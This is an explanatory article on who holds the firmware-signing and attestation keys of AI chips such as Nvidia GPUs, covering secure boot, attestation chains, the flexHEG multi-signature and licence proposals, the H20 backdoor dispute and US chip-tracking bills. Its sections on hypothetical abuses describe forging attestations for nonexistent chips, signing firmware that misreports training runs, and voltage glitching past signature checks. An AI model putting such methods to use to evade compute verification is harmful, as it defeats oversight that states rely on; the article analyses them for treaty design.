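# Splitting firmware-signing and attestation keys between rival states

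## The keys an AI chip trusts, and who holds them

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) that works alongside thousands of others in a data centre. Before any other software starts, the chip loads its firmware, the low-level code that controls it, and accepts only firmware digitally signed by its vendor, the company that designed it. The vendor also vouches for each chip it makes, so the chip can prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and which firmware it is running. This is called attestation. Firmware signing and attestation each rely on secret keys, and Nvidia, the largest vendor, controls both sets for its own GPUs.

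Nvidia built these features so that customers who rent computing power could keep their data private from the provider. People who work on arms control for AI have since become interested in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, and it lists security features inside chips among six possible ways to check. It also warns of a severe weakness in these features: the supplier may be untrustworthy. A chip's attestations are convincing only to someone who trusts whoever holds its keys. This is the reason for the proposal to split the keys between rival states, so that neither a single state nor the vendor could use them alone.

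### Hashes, signatures and the box that holds the key

A hash is a short number computed from a file of any length. Nvidia's GPUs use a hash function called SHA-384, which always gives 384 bits, usually written as 96 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same file by comparing only those 96 characters.

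A digital signature ties a hash to the owner of a key. The owner has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In RSA, the scheme that Nvidia uses for the firmware described below, the arithmetic works like this with toy numbers. Multiply two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. Publish 33 and the exponent 3, and keep the exponent 7 secret. To sign a file whose hash is 4, raise 4 to the seventh power and take the remainder on division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature: 16 cubed is 4,096, and dividing that by 33 leaves 4, the hash again. Whoever can split 33 into 3 and 11 can also work out the secret exponent, so the toy version protects nothing. Put a number of about 3,000 bits in place of 33 and no existing computer can find the factors. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.)

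A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, but it is not evidence that the file does what its author claims.

Anyone who copies a private key can sign whatever they like, indefinitely, without the owner noticing. Companies with valuable keys therefore keep them in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates the key internally and signs with it on request but never releases it. Staff, often several together, unlock the HSM with cards or passwords. This protects well against theft but does little to stop an authorised person from submitting the wrong firmware, because the HSM typically receives only a 48-byte hash, which doesn't show whether the firmware is hostile.

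### From power-on to running firmware

Three generations of Nvidia GPUs, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, offer confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data encrypted or isolated from whoever operates the data centre. Much of the mechanism is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the Hopper-generation H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's drivers and the chip and comparing it with patents. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the boot sequence for Hopper and Blackwell.

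When power comes on, a small security processor on the GPU starts without waiting for the host computer. It first runs its boot ROM, code fixed in the silicon at the factory that nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM checks the signature on the security processor's firmware. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller also checks this firmware, which must pass both checks.

The driver on the host then sends the security processor the memory address of the next piece of firmware, along with a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor runs that firmware, which then checks and loads the much larger program that manages the GPU from then on. Engineers call the whole sequence, in which each stage checks the next before handing over control, secure boot.

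A forger could sign hostile firmware, send their own public key with it, and pass the signature check unless the chip had something permanent to compare that key with. Vendors therefore usually put their public key, or a hash of it to save space, in the boot ROM or in fuses, which are tiny links that the factory can burn once and nobody can restore. The kernel documentation doesn't describe how Nvidia does this. Whatever the method, the stored value determines whose signatures the chip accepts for its whole life, and the parties to a later treaty cannot change it unless the designers left room for another key.

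A correct signature is not quite enough, because an old version of the firmware keeps its valid signature even after Nvidia fixes a flaw in a newer one. An attacker could reinstall the old version and use the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, written for the company's Jetson line of small computers, describes a version number in the software and another in fuses whose bits can go from 0 to 1 and never back. At boot the chip compares the two and blocks software that is too old. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a similar rule for data-centre hardware, under which a Hopper system with firmware 1.8.0 or later has no supported way back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This is awkward for rival states, because once an update raises the counter, a state that later finds something it dislikes in the new version cannot return to the old one.

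NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that once the firmware is running, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. Secure boot therefore hinders well-meaning outsiders as well as attackers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers reprogramming existing chips to help verify an agreement, and concludes that this would probably need substantial help from the chips' designers, whose signatures the new firmware would require.

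### From a challenge to a verdict

Secure boot protects the chip, but somebody on another continent cannot see it happen. Attestation is meant to supply the evidence.

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key, called the device key, into the fuses of each H100 and keeps the matching public key so it can issue a certificate for it, as Nvidia explained when it introduced the feature. In the Blackwell generation, the device key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

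The party that wants proof runs a program called a verifier, which sends the GPU a random 32-byte number. The GPU has to include that number in its signed reply, which stops anyone from replaying an old one. The reply is a report with 64 records, each holding a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware it has loaded. Changing the firmware therefore changes the attestation key, at least where the measurements cover the part that changed.

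The verifier can believe the signature because of a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain thing. Gu and colleagues traced the chain from the bottom up. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the certificate for the device key. The next two certificates are for the provisioning authority and the chip model. The last is Nvidia's root certificate, which is self-signed, so the verifier has to take it on trust. The verifier discards the copy of the root that the driver supplies and uses its own, since a compromised driver could otherwise deliver a forged chain that includes a forged root.

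The verifier then checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. From another Nvidia server, it downloads the reference values, which are the hashes that approved firmware and drivers should produce. The files containing these values come from the same builds as the software, and their signatures chain to a separate Nvidia root. If the hashes in the report match, the GPU passes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell, too, the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch and chains to the manufacturer's root of trust. Nvidia says the exchange typically happens once, at start-up, so assurance after that depends on the hardware lock against changing firmware.

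A state could write its own verifier, which would remove one dependence on Nvidia but leave the others. Intel sells a rival attestation service that can check Nvidia GPUs locally, but the reference values and certificate status still come from Nvidia. Nvidia offers an on-site version for isolated networks that keeps cached copies of both, but access requires an agreement with the company, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Cached revocation data also becomes outdated.

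Nertney and Mandakolathur present attestation as the extra step that confirms that hardware vendors "did the right thing". It is useful for detecting a dishonest data-centre operator or tampering with a shipment, but almost useless for detecting dishonesty by Nvidia, because Nvidia supplies everything that the verifier compares the chip with. Their white paper lists the threats that the design covers and those it leaves out, such as sophisticated physical attacks, but a dishonest Nvidia is on neither list. That omission is reasonable for a commercial customer, but a dishonest Nvidia is most of what a foreign ministry would need to guard against.

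### Four powers, and what a hostile holder could do with them

The vendor can sign firmware, endorse device keys, publish reference values and revoke chips. Internet engineers' vocabulary for attestation has separate names for the endorser and the provider of reference values, and Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company filling both roles for its networking products. In principle, a treaty could give each of the four powers to a different party, so this section considers them separately. The abuses below are hypothetical, but they require only the mechanisms already described.

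An agreement might cap the size of training runs and rely on firmware to log what each chip does. The holder of the signing key could then sign a version that records a huge training run as ordinary use of a finished model, and every chip would accept it. The attestation report would correctly give the hash of the altered firmware, so the outcome would depend on who controls the reference values. If the same party does, it can add the new hash to the list and every chip will pass. If another party does and has refused to add the hash, the mismatch reveals the swap, but that party would only refuse if someone had already found the false logging in the code. The signing key could also be used against the chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne discuss firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator for the chip to keep working, and a hostile signer could add a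 similar requirement unannounced.

Whoever controls the reference values can also make genuine chips fail attestation. Something similar has already happened by accident. Nvidia repaired certain Hopper GPUs by burning fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements, and with some driver versions these genuine chips could fail attestation. Nvidia issued an advisory explaining that the failures were not a security vulnerability. Customers could accept that explanation, but a state whose rival's chips had just failed inspection would have only the vendor's word for it. A hostile publisher could also cause the same failures on purpose by leaving out the hashes of firmware that the other side relies on.

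Anyone who can endorse device keys can also certify a chip that does not exist. The forger generates a key pair on an ordinary computer and signs a certificate identifying the public key as a GPU's. The computer has no GPU firmware to measure, so it answers challenges by copying the expected hashes from the published reference values and signing them. A state that had declared 10,000 GPUs could use software to answer for 2,000 of them while the real ones trained a forbidden model elsewhere. In a document on its network switches, Nvidia places the root key with a central service and an intermediate key at headquarters, with further keys for each manufacturing facility that certify devices directly. If GPUs follow the same pattern, as the provisioning certificate in their chain suggests, the forger would need only one factory's key, not the root key. Revoking that factory's certificate would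 also make every genuine chip it had certified fail attestation.

False revocation is the crudest of the abuses. Revoking a chip changes an entry in Nvidia's status service but does not switch the chip off, so the effect depends on how verifiers respond. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user who meets a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. Under an agreement that counts only attested chips, a state could lose the lawful use of a whole data centre, or of an entire product line if the key holder revoked the certificate for the chip model. The state could also appear guilty of a violation, because from outside, a chip that cannot attest looks much like one whose owner refuses to allow attestation. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate with verification could count as presumptive evidence of a violation, as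 in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Whose side the vendor is on

Four parties have a stake in this arrangement. The first is the state being checked, which keeps the chips in its own buildings and controls the host computers, the network and the power supply. It may want to cheat, but even if it is honest, it may worry that the chips will leak its models, stop working in a crisis or falsely indicate a violation. The second is the state doing the checking, which wants to catch violations and might be willing to spy in the process. In any agreement between equals, each state has both roles.

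The vendor wants to sell chips, keep its designs secret and fix bugs quickly. It has good commercial reasons not to misuse its keys, since discovery would ruin its sales abroad. But a vendor is subject to the law of the country where it is based, and the government of that country is the fourth party. Governments already tell vendors what they may do with their chips. The United States, as Baker and colleagues point out, restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. An order to sign a particular piece of firmware would go much further, and it might come with a ban on disclosing it.

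That government is also likely to be one of the two states in the agreement, which would make the evidence more reliable for one state than the other. If Washington and Beijing made a deal covering Nvidia chips, a friendly company would hold the vendor's powers when Washington checked a Chinese data centre. Washington's main technical worry would be a physical attack on the chips, such as one that extracts their device keys. When Beijing checked an American data centre, a pass would mean that the chips met Nvidia's requirements, but they would also pass if Nvidia were helping the United States hide a violation. If the chips came from a Chinese vendor, Washington would have this problem instead.

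Petrie and Aarne already have the design goal that a chip's verification rules change only when enough pre-specified parties have authorised the update. But signing firmware is one of four powers, and the vendor would still design the chip. Would dividing these powers allow two states that deeply distrust each other to rely on the same chip?

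## The case for requiring several states to sign

The most detailed plan for dividing these powers is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It began with David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who wanted chips to enforce rules that many states had agreed on and none could rewrite alone. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), gave the aim as "high confidence among all strategic players" that nobody had the technical means to break the rules unilaterally. ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, then commissioned three reports, published in April 2025: an overview, a technical volume by Petrie and Aarne, and a volume on international security.

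### A second processor beside the AI chip

Rival powers could avoid much of the problem if a neutral inspector looked at everything and reported only whether each side was complying. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers could agree on an inspector, and they propose a device to do the job instead.

They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, has access to the data and instructions passing in both directions, and can sign statements about them, for example that a training run stayed below a certain size. It can also enforce rules by stopping the AI chip. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, a separate detector wipes the secret keys and can burn out fuses so that the AI chip never works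 again. (The 2024 memo suggested nanothermite, an incendiary, for this.)

Under this plan the states sign the guarantee processor's firmware. The GPU next to it could keep running firmware that only Nvidia signs, as long as the guarantee processor can check what the GPU is doing. Petrie and Aarne would put the guarantee processor on the path by which data enters and leaves the GPU, and have it repeat a random sample of the GPU's calculations. For this they would like it to be about as fast as one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip. Because the processor would be so small, its designers could also publish the whole design for foreign experts to audit, which Nvidia is unlikely to do with a GPU.

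In Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea, the device would enforce the rules by itself and report to nobody, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also limit future rules, so that later updates could not turn the chips into surveillance tools. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, gave up much of this for the early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody could justify treating a new device as flawless, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of chips. Limiting future rules is even harder, because somebody would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then write that definition into a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. The remaining protection against a bad update is the requirement that several parties consent to it.

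### Counting the signatures

In place of the manufacturer's single signature, Petrie and Aarne propose a check that at least k of n named parties have signed, and give a page of pseudocode for it. The guarantee processor starts with the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, its own table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number k. It then proceeds as follows:

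1. It hashes the firmware file and opens an empty list of counted signers.
2. It takes the next signature and looks up the signer's name in its table. If the name is missing, it skips that signature.
3. If it has already counted this signer, it skips the signature, so that no state can vote twice.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using the public key in its own table. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to the list.
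5. Once the list has k names, it accepts the firmware. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the firmware.

Suppose the table lists five states, A to E, and k is 3. An update arrives with six signatures: two from A, one from an unlisted state F, one that B made for an earlier version, and one each from C and D. The chip counts A only once. It doesn't count F, which is not in the table, or B, whose signature does not match the new hash. A, C and D make three, so the chip accepts the update. If D had refused to sign, the chip would have kept its existing firmware.

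The rival states would use a multi-signature, in which each signs separately with its own key in its own hardware security module (HSM). They would not have to perform a joint calculation, as they would to produce a threshold signature.

The rule's security depends on protecting the table and k. An attacker who could set k to 1, or add three invented states to the table, would not need to forge a signature. Petrie and Aarne allow an approved update to change both, which lets new members join and states replace their keys. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this would also let A, C and D sign an update that permanently removes B and E. The pseudocode doesn't check version numbers, so a real chip would also need rollback protection.

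The check also has to be somewhere the vendor can't replace it, either in the chip's boot ROM or in a separate processor that never trusted the vendor's key. If Nvidia instead added it to the firmware of GPUs already in use, those GPUs would still accept firmware signed with Nvidia's original key, so Nvidia could later sign a version without the check.

Petrie and Aarne would also let k vary with the kind of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within a preset range might need only a smaller majority. A new program can do anything, including misreport what the chip is doing, so each state would want time to study it. But if the states have already approved firmware that caps training runs, with a cap adjustable between two limits, moving the cap within those limits cannot introduce a hidden function. The signers only have to decide whether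 they like the new figure, so they can act faster, which may matter if AI is advancing quickly and the old figure is out of date.

### Everyone signs, and signatures expire

For an agreement between major powers, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sets k equal to n, so every approver must sign every change. The approvers would be a small group of major states or blocs, and the factory would install their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states could join as a bloc that acts as a single approver.

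The main alternative to unanimity is a vote, in which states might have different numbers of votes and even a large company might negotiate one. But a majority could then use the firmware against a particular member. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. If the rule needed four of five votes, a state with one vote could not block it. They expect any major state to insist on enough votes to protect itself, which brings the arrangement close to unanimity. The disadvantage is that a new restriction has to satisfy the approver least worried about the risk, and agreement takes longer with each approver added.

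Each version of the firmware also has an update lifetime, written into the version itself and measured by a clock on the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest three months as an example, and perhaps one month for the earliest versions, which are likely to have bugs. A device that reaches the deadline without new firmware locks itself, or falls back on a restricted set of uses if its designers provided one. (A majority of approvers could extend the current version if they failed to agree on the next.)

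If firmware had no expiry date, a state could sign a stricter rule and then not install it. Attestation would reveal the old version on chips that respond, but the state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Rollback protection does not solve this problem, because it cannot make a chip install new firmware. The state could wait for everyone else to install the new version, and then be the only one still able to do what the new rule forbids. With a three-month firmware lifetime, it could do this for at most three months.

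### Permission to run

Firmware signing controls which code a chip may load. An operating licence is a separate signed message that lets the chip keep working for a limited time, whatever code it has loaded. Petrie and colleagues call expiring licences the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip's owner controls every cable into the building and could block a shutdown command, but would gain nothing by blocking a new licence, because the chip stops when its current one expires.

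Licences can also enforce updates. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each licence specifies the oldest firmware it will work with, so a chip that has missed an update stops when its current licence ends. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because somebody can carry the licence in by hand or send it over a one-way link that lets no data out. With three-month licences, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences bring new rules into force sooner but have to be delivered more often.

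If five governments must all sign new firmware, each can block a change it dislikes, but if they must all sign a licence, any one of them can switch off everybody's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie mention the reverse arrangement, in which a licence from any one state is enough, so a chip stops only if all of them refuse. This protects the owner very well but does little to restrain governments, since each could go on licensing its own data centres whatever the others thought. A treaty could reasonably require every signature for firmware and only one for a licence, or something in between, depending on whether its members feared an attack on their chips more than a rival's unchecked use of its own.

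Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to slow AI development in his January 2025 essay "d/acc: one year later" (also published in translation as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*). According to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, he would put a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, which would need three signatures every week from major international bodies, one of them non-military, to keep running. He wants this to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

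Each signature in Buterin's scheme would let every chip run for a week, so the signers could not quietly keep an ally's data centre going while shutting down its rival's. He adds that the chip could demand proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, a public ledger, which would prevent the signers from issuing them in secret. In flexHEG, a licence can be specific to one device, which Buterin's scheme rules out. If a government reports that 5,000 of its chips have gone missing, the others can withhold licences for those chips and restore some confidence that nobody is using them. Device-specific licences also let the signers single out a particular owner.

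Buterin's signers would also have much less to understand. They would decide once a week whether AI computing should continue, without reading any code. Their signatures would therefore not verify the code, and whoever held the firmware key could still replace it, perhaps with a version that no longer required the signatures. The weekly decision could be enforced only if the firmware were also protected. Bitcoinist reports that Buterin expects global agreement to take the "hard work of actually trying to cooperate", which he prefers to letting one great power dominate.

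### What a state would get in return

Suppose that Washington and Beijing are both approvers under the unanimous rule. The case for joining then goes like this:

1. A chip's reports are only as trustworthy as its firmware, and at present a vendor, or a government that can give the vendor orders, can sign a replacement alone.
2. If every replacement needs both capitals' signatures, neither can make one alone, and the vendor cannot make one even with the help of its own government.
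3. Beijing can therefore study a version before signing it, and know that every working device in an American data centre runs either that version or another that Beijing has signed. Washington knows the same about devices in China.
4. Each also knows that nobody can send its own devices an update that spies on it or shuts them down, because the update would need its signature.

An honest state has to keep these devices in its own data centres, so requiring several states to sign the firmware protects it from its rival as well as restraining that rival. This protection is easy to overlook because much writing on verification concentrates on catching cheats.

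Aarne and Petrie see a further benefit if the firmware enforces rules as well as reporting on them. A state could not abandon the rules overnight, because it could not rewrite them alone. It could still start making chips without the mechanism, but the others would have time to react. They think this could reduce the danger when a state with a strong military is falling behind in AI. Such a state may be tempted to use its military advantage while it still has one. An assured say in how its rivals later use AI would give it a reason to wait.

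This case rests on three assumptions. First, the signers have to be independent. Under unanimity, a single honest approver with a secure key can stop a hostile update, but under a 3-of-5 rule it takes three. Second, the signers have to understand what they are signing, since five governments can approve a well-hidden flaw as easily as one can. Third, the scheme has to cover most of the computing power that matters, because a rule for flexHEG devices doesn't restrict ordinary GPUs.

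The factory has to install the right public keys in a genuine device. Aarne and Petrie would station a representative of each bloc at the production sites and take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. For 100 devices, the chance is just under 10%. This protects reasonably well against an attempt to hide a huge training run, which would take many chips, but poorly against the theft of a powerful model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

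Finally, the chip must not let anyone bypass the signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe a known attack on secure boot in which the attacker loads false firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature. An unprotected chip can then wrongly accept the firmware. Extra signers may not help much, because the attack interferes with the chip's decision rather than the cryptography. If the processor decides by a single comparison with k, the required number of signatures, disturbing that comparison can bypass the check whether k is one or five. Designers can make the chip repeat the check and compare the results, and the sealed enclosure is meant to keep attackers away from the power supply.

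### The proponents' own reservations

Aarne and Petrie designed this machinery for compulsory rules, but they think an agreement without them would probably be more stable. The devices would then only verify compliance. They would not prevent a state from breaking the limits, but the other states would find out and could stop complying too.

The argument depends on how much a state gains by breaking the agreement first. Suppose one state secretly finds a way around the enforcement on its own chips. The other state's chips still enforce the limits, and it cannot remove them with an update because the update needs the cheating state's signature. It must find its own way around the enforcement while the cheating state pulls ahead. If the devices only verify compliance, the other state can abandon the limits the same day.

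Aarne and Petrie support this with a simple model of two states in a race. It suggests that both will stay in the agreement if they value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, if defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, and if an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. As a rough calculation, if the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe 0, then defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.01, nearly the same as staying. A slightly greater risk, or a catastrophe worse than defeat, would make staying the better choice. But if secretly escaping the rules raised the chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would be at risk.

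Their conclusion also weakens the case for unanimous signing. When the devices only verify, Petrie and Aarne would let owners choose whether to install updates, since attestation shows which version each device is running. A state that sees a hash it never approved can reject that device's reports, so it may not need the power to stop the firmware from loading, provided that the attestation is accurate.

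The scheme was still far from ready when the reports came out. The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that measures a chip's power consumption. They estimated that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. If it proved easy to fit to existing hardware, they thought deployment could follow in two to four years, so no state or vendor would have had a finished system to adopt before 2027. If chip designers had to build it into new products, they estimated that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work to displace the others in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne did not expect governments to want such a system until those governments believed that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

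## The case for vendor custody, national keys or checks outside the chip

Joint signing would need new hardware, new institutions and governments willing to wait for each other's signatures. There are three simpler alternatives. The vendor could keep its keys, as Nvidia does now. Each state could run only chips that trust its own keys, and some Chinese processors already work this way. Or inspectors could gather most of their evidence outside the chip, so that a dishonest key holder would do less damage.

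### Leaving the keys with the vendor

The vendor designed the chip, so its engineers are usually best able to repair it. If they hold the only signing key, they can release a fix as soon as they have tested it. If five governments also had to sign, each would want to read the change first and would learn about the flaw from it. Any of the five could then attack data centres that had not yet installed the fix, including those of the other signers.

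Responsibility is also clearer with one signer. If Nvidia signs bad firmware, its customers can sue it or buy from another company. If five governments signed it jointly, customers could do little, and each government could point out that the other four had approved the same file. A hospital that buys a GPU may also reasonably object to a foreign ministry having a say in how the GPU works.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) opposes proposals for hardware that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent, and denies that Nvidia's GPUs contain any. The company argues that such a control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who got hold of it could use it against the medical scanners, radar systems and data centres that depend on GPUs. It compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the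 parking brake. Nvidia accepts software that the owner can choose to use, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. The statement doesn't discuss joint signing.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could decrypt messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat this access by guessing a checksum with only 65,536 possible values. Nvidia does not mention that the government had split its copy of each key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury, so that neither could decrypt anything alone. This did little to reassure critics, partly because both agencies belonged to the same government. Clipper is therefore weak evidence against splitting keys between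 rivals, though it does show that splitting a key cannot fix a badly designed mechanism.

Nvidia's objection to single points of control also applies to its own signing key. Whoever holds that key can sign firmware that stops a GPU from working after its next reset. A firmware update could add a kill switch even if Nvidia is right that its chips have none today.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, with performance reduced to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain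 and submit supporting documents.

Nvidia's August statement followed within a week. The company published it in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It came from David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes him as a former US government cybersecurity official, a background that probably did not help persuade Beijing.

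The Chinese regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence, but the American press had already reported grounds for its suspicion. That spring, US congressman Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, had said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. The independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. Foster was planning a bill that would also stop chips from booting if they lacked a proper export licence.

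Nvidia and the regulator could both have been partly right. A GPU with a device key, attestation and updatable firmware has most of what a tracking system needs, even if nobody has built one. Nvidia also had no good way to prove its denial. It could offer documents or a chip's signed report of its firmware, but the regulator would have to trust Nvidia to trust the signatures.

Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they told large technology companies to stop ordering another of Nvidia's AI chips. But in January 2026, Reuters reported in a photo caption carried by the Washington Examiner that Beijing had cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200. It described this as a shift, as Beijing weighed its need for AI chips against its wish to develop its own. So a state may tolerate foreign keys in commercial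 data centres when it needs the computing power. Relying on the same keys to check whether a military rival was keeping an agreement would be riskier.

### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make part of the regulator's fear official American policy. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). To catch chips smuggled to China, the bill would require companies to equip chips with technology that verifies their location before exporting them. The House Select Committee on China's text of the bill would also require exporters to report credible information that someone had moved a chip or tampered with its location-verification mechanism.

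One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method works only while the device key stays inside the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from another computer.

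Critics and supporters disagree about where this would lead. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the bill would also have officials assess further mechanisms, which might check what a chip is computing, slow it down or disable it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the draft requires no kill switch and leaves the more invasive measures to a feasibility study. Both can be true, but a Chinese buyer would still have to consider that Congress could later require a measure the bill only asks officials to study, and that Nvidia could deliver it as firmware.

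The industry's technical objection has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100. In November, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

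The House Foreign Affairs Committee had meanwhile approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July 2026, plans emerged in the Senate to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a Chinese embassy spokesman had told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

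On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add a group of export-control bills to the defence package. His was the last approval they needed to join it, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The bills were not yet law, and congressional leaders expected to release the whole package within days.

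Nvidia had already announced, on 30 November, that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg described the policy as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The policy doesn't make Nvidia's 2025 denial false, since Fleet Intelligence is openly announced and is not a kill switch. But in 2025 Nvidia had distinguished acceptable software from back doors partly by whether the user could choose it, and these cloud companies no longer have that choice.

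Nvidia's new policy shows the main weakness of vendor custody as a basis for an agreement between rivals, which is that a vendor is accountable first to its own government. In the same announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called protecting US national security one of the company's core priorities. Foster plans another bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. If these licences depended on Nvidia's firmware, Nvidia would have to sign it. The licences would also come under the law of one state, whereas some versions of flexHEG would require several states to agree before a chip lost its licence.

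### Chips that trust only national keys

A government worried about such laws could stop using chips that trust foreign keys. Hygon, a Chinese company, sells server processors that show how this can work even with a foreign design. AMD, an American chip company, agreed in 2016 to license its Zen processor design to a joint venture in China. In 2018, Hygon's engineers asked the Linux maintainers to support their first processor and explained that it shared most of its architecture with AMD's own.

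Hygon, not AMD, owns the security system on Hygon's chips. AMD's server chips can encrypt the memory of each customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others, and attest to what that machine is running. Hygon's version, China Secure Virtualization, uses Chinese national algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. On an AMD chip, the certificates behind an attestation lead from the individual chip to an AMD signing key and then to AMD's root key. Hygon kept this structure but replaced AMD's signing and root keys with its own. A program can therefore verify that a Hygon chip is genuine without contacting AMD.

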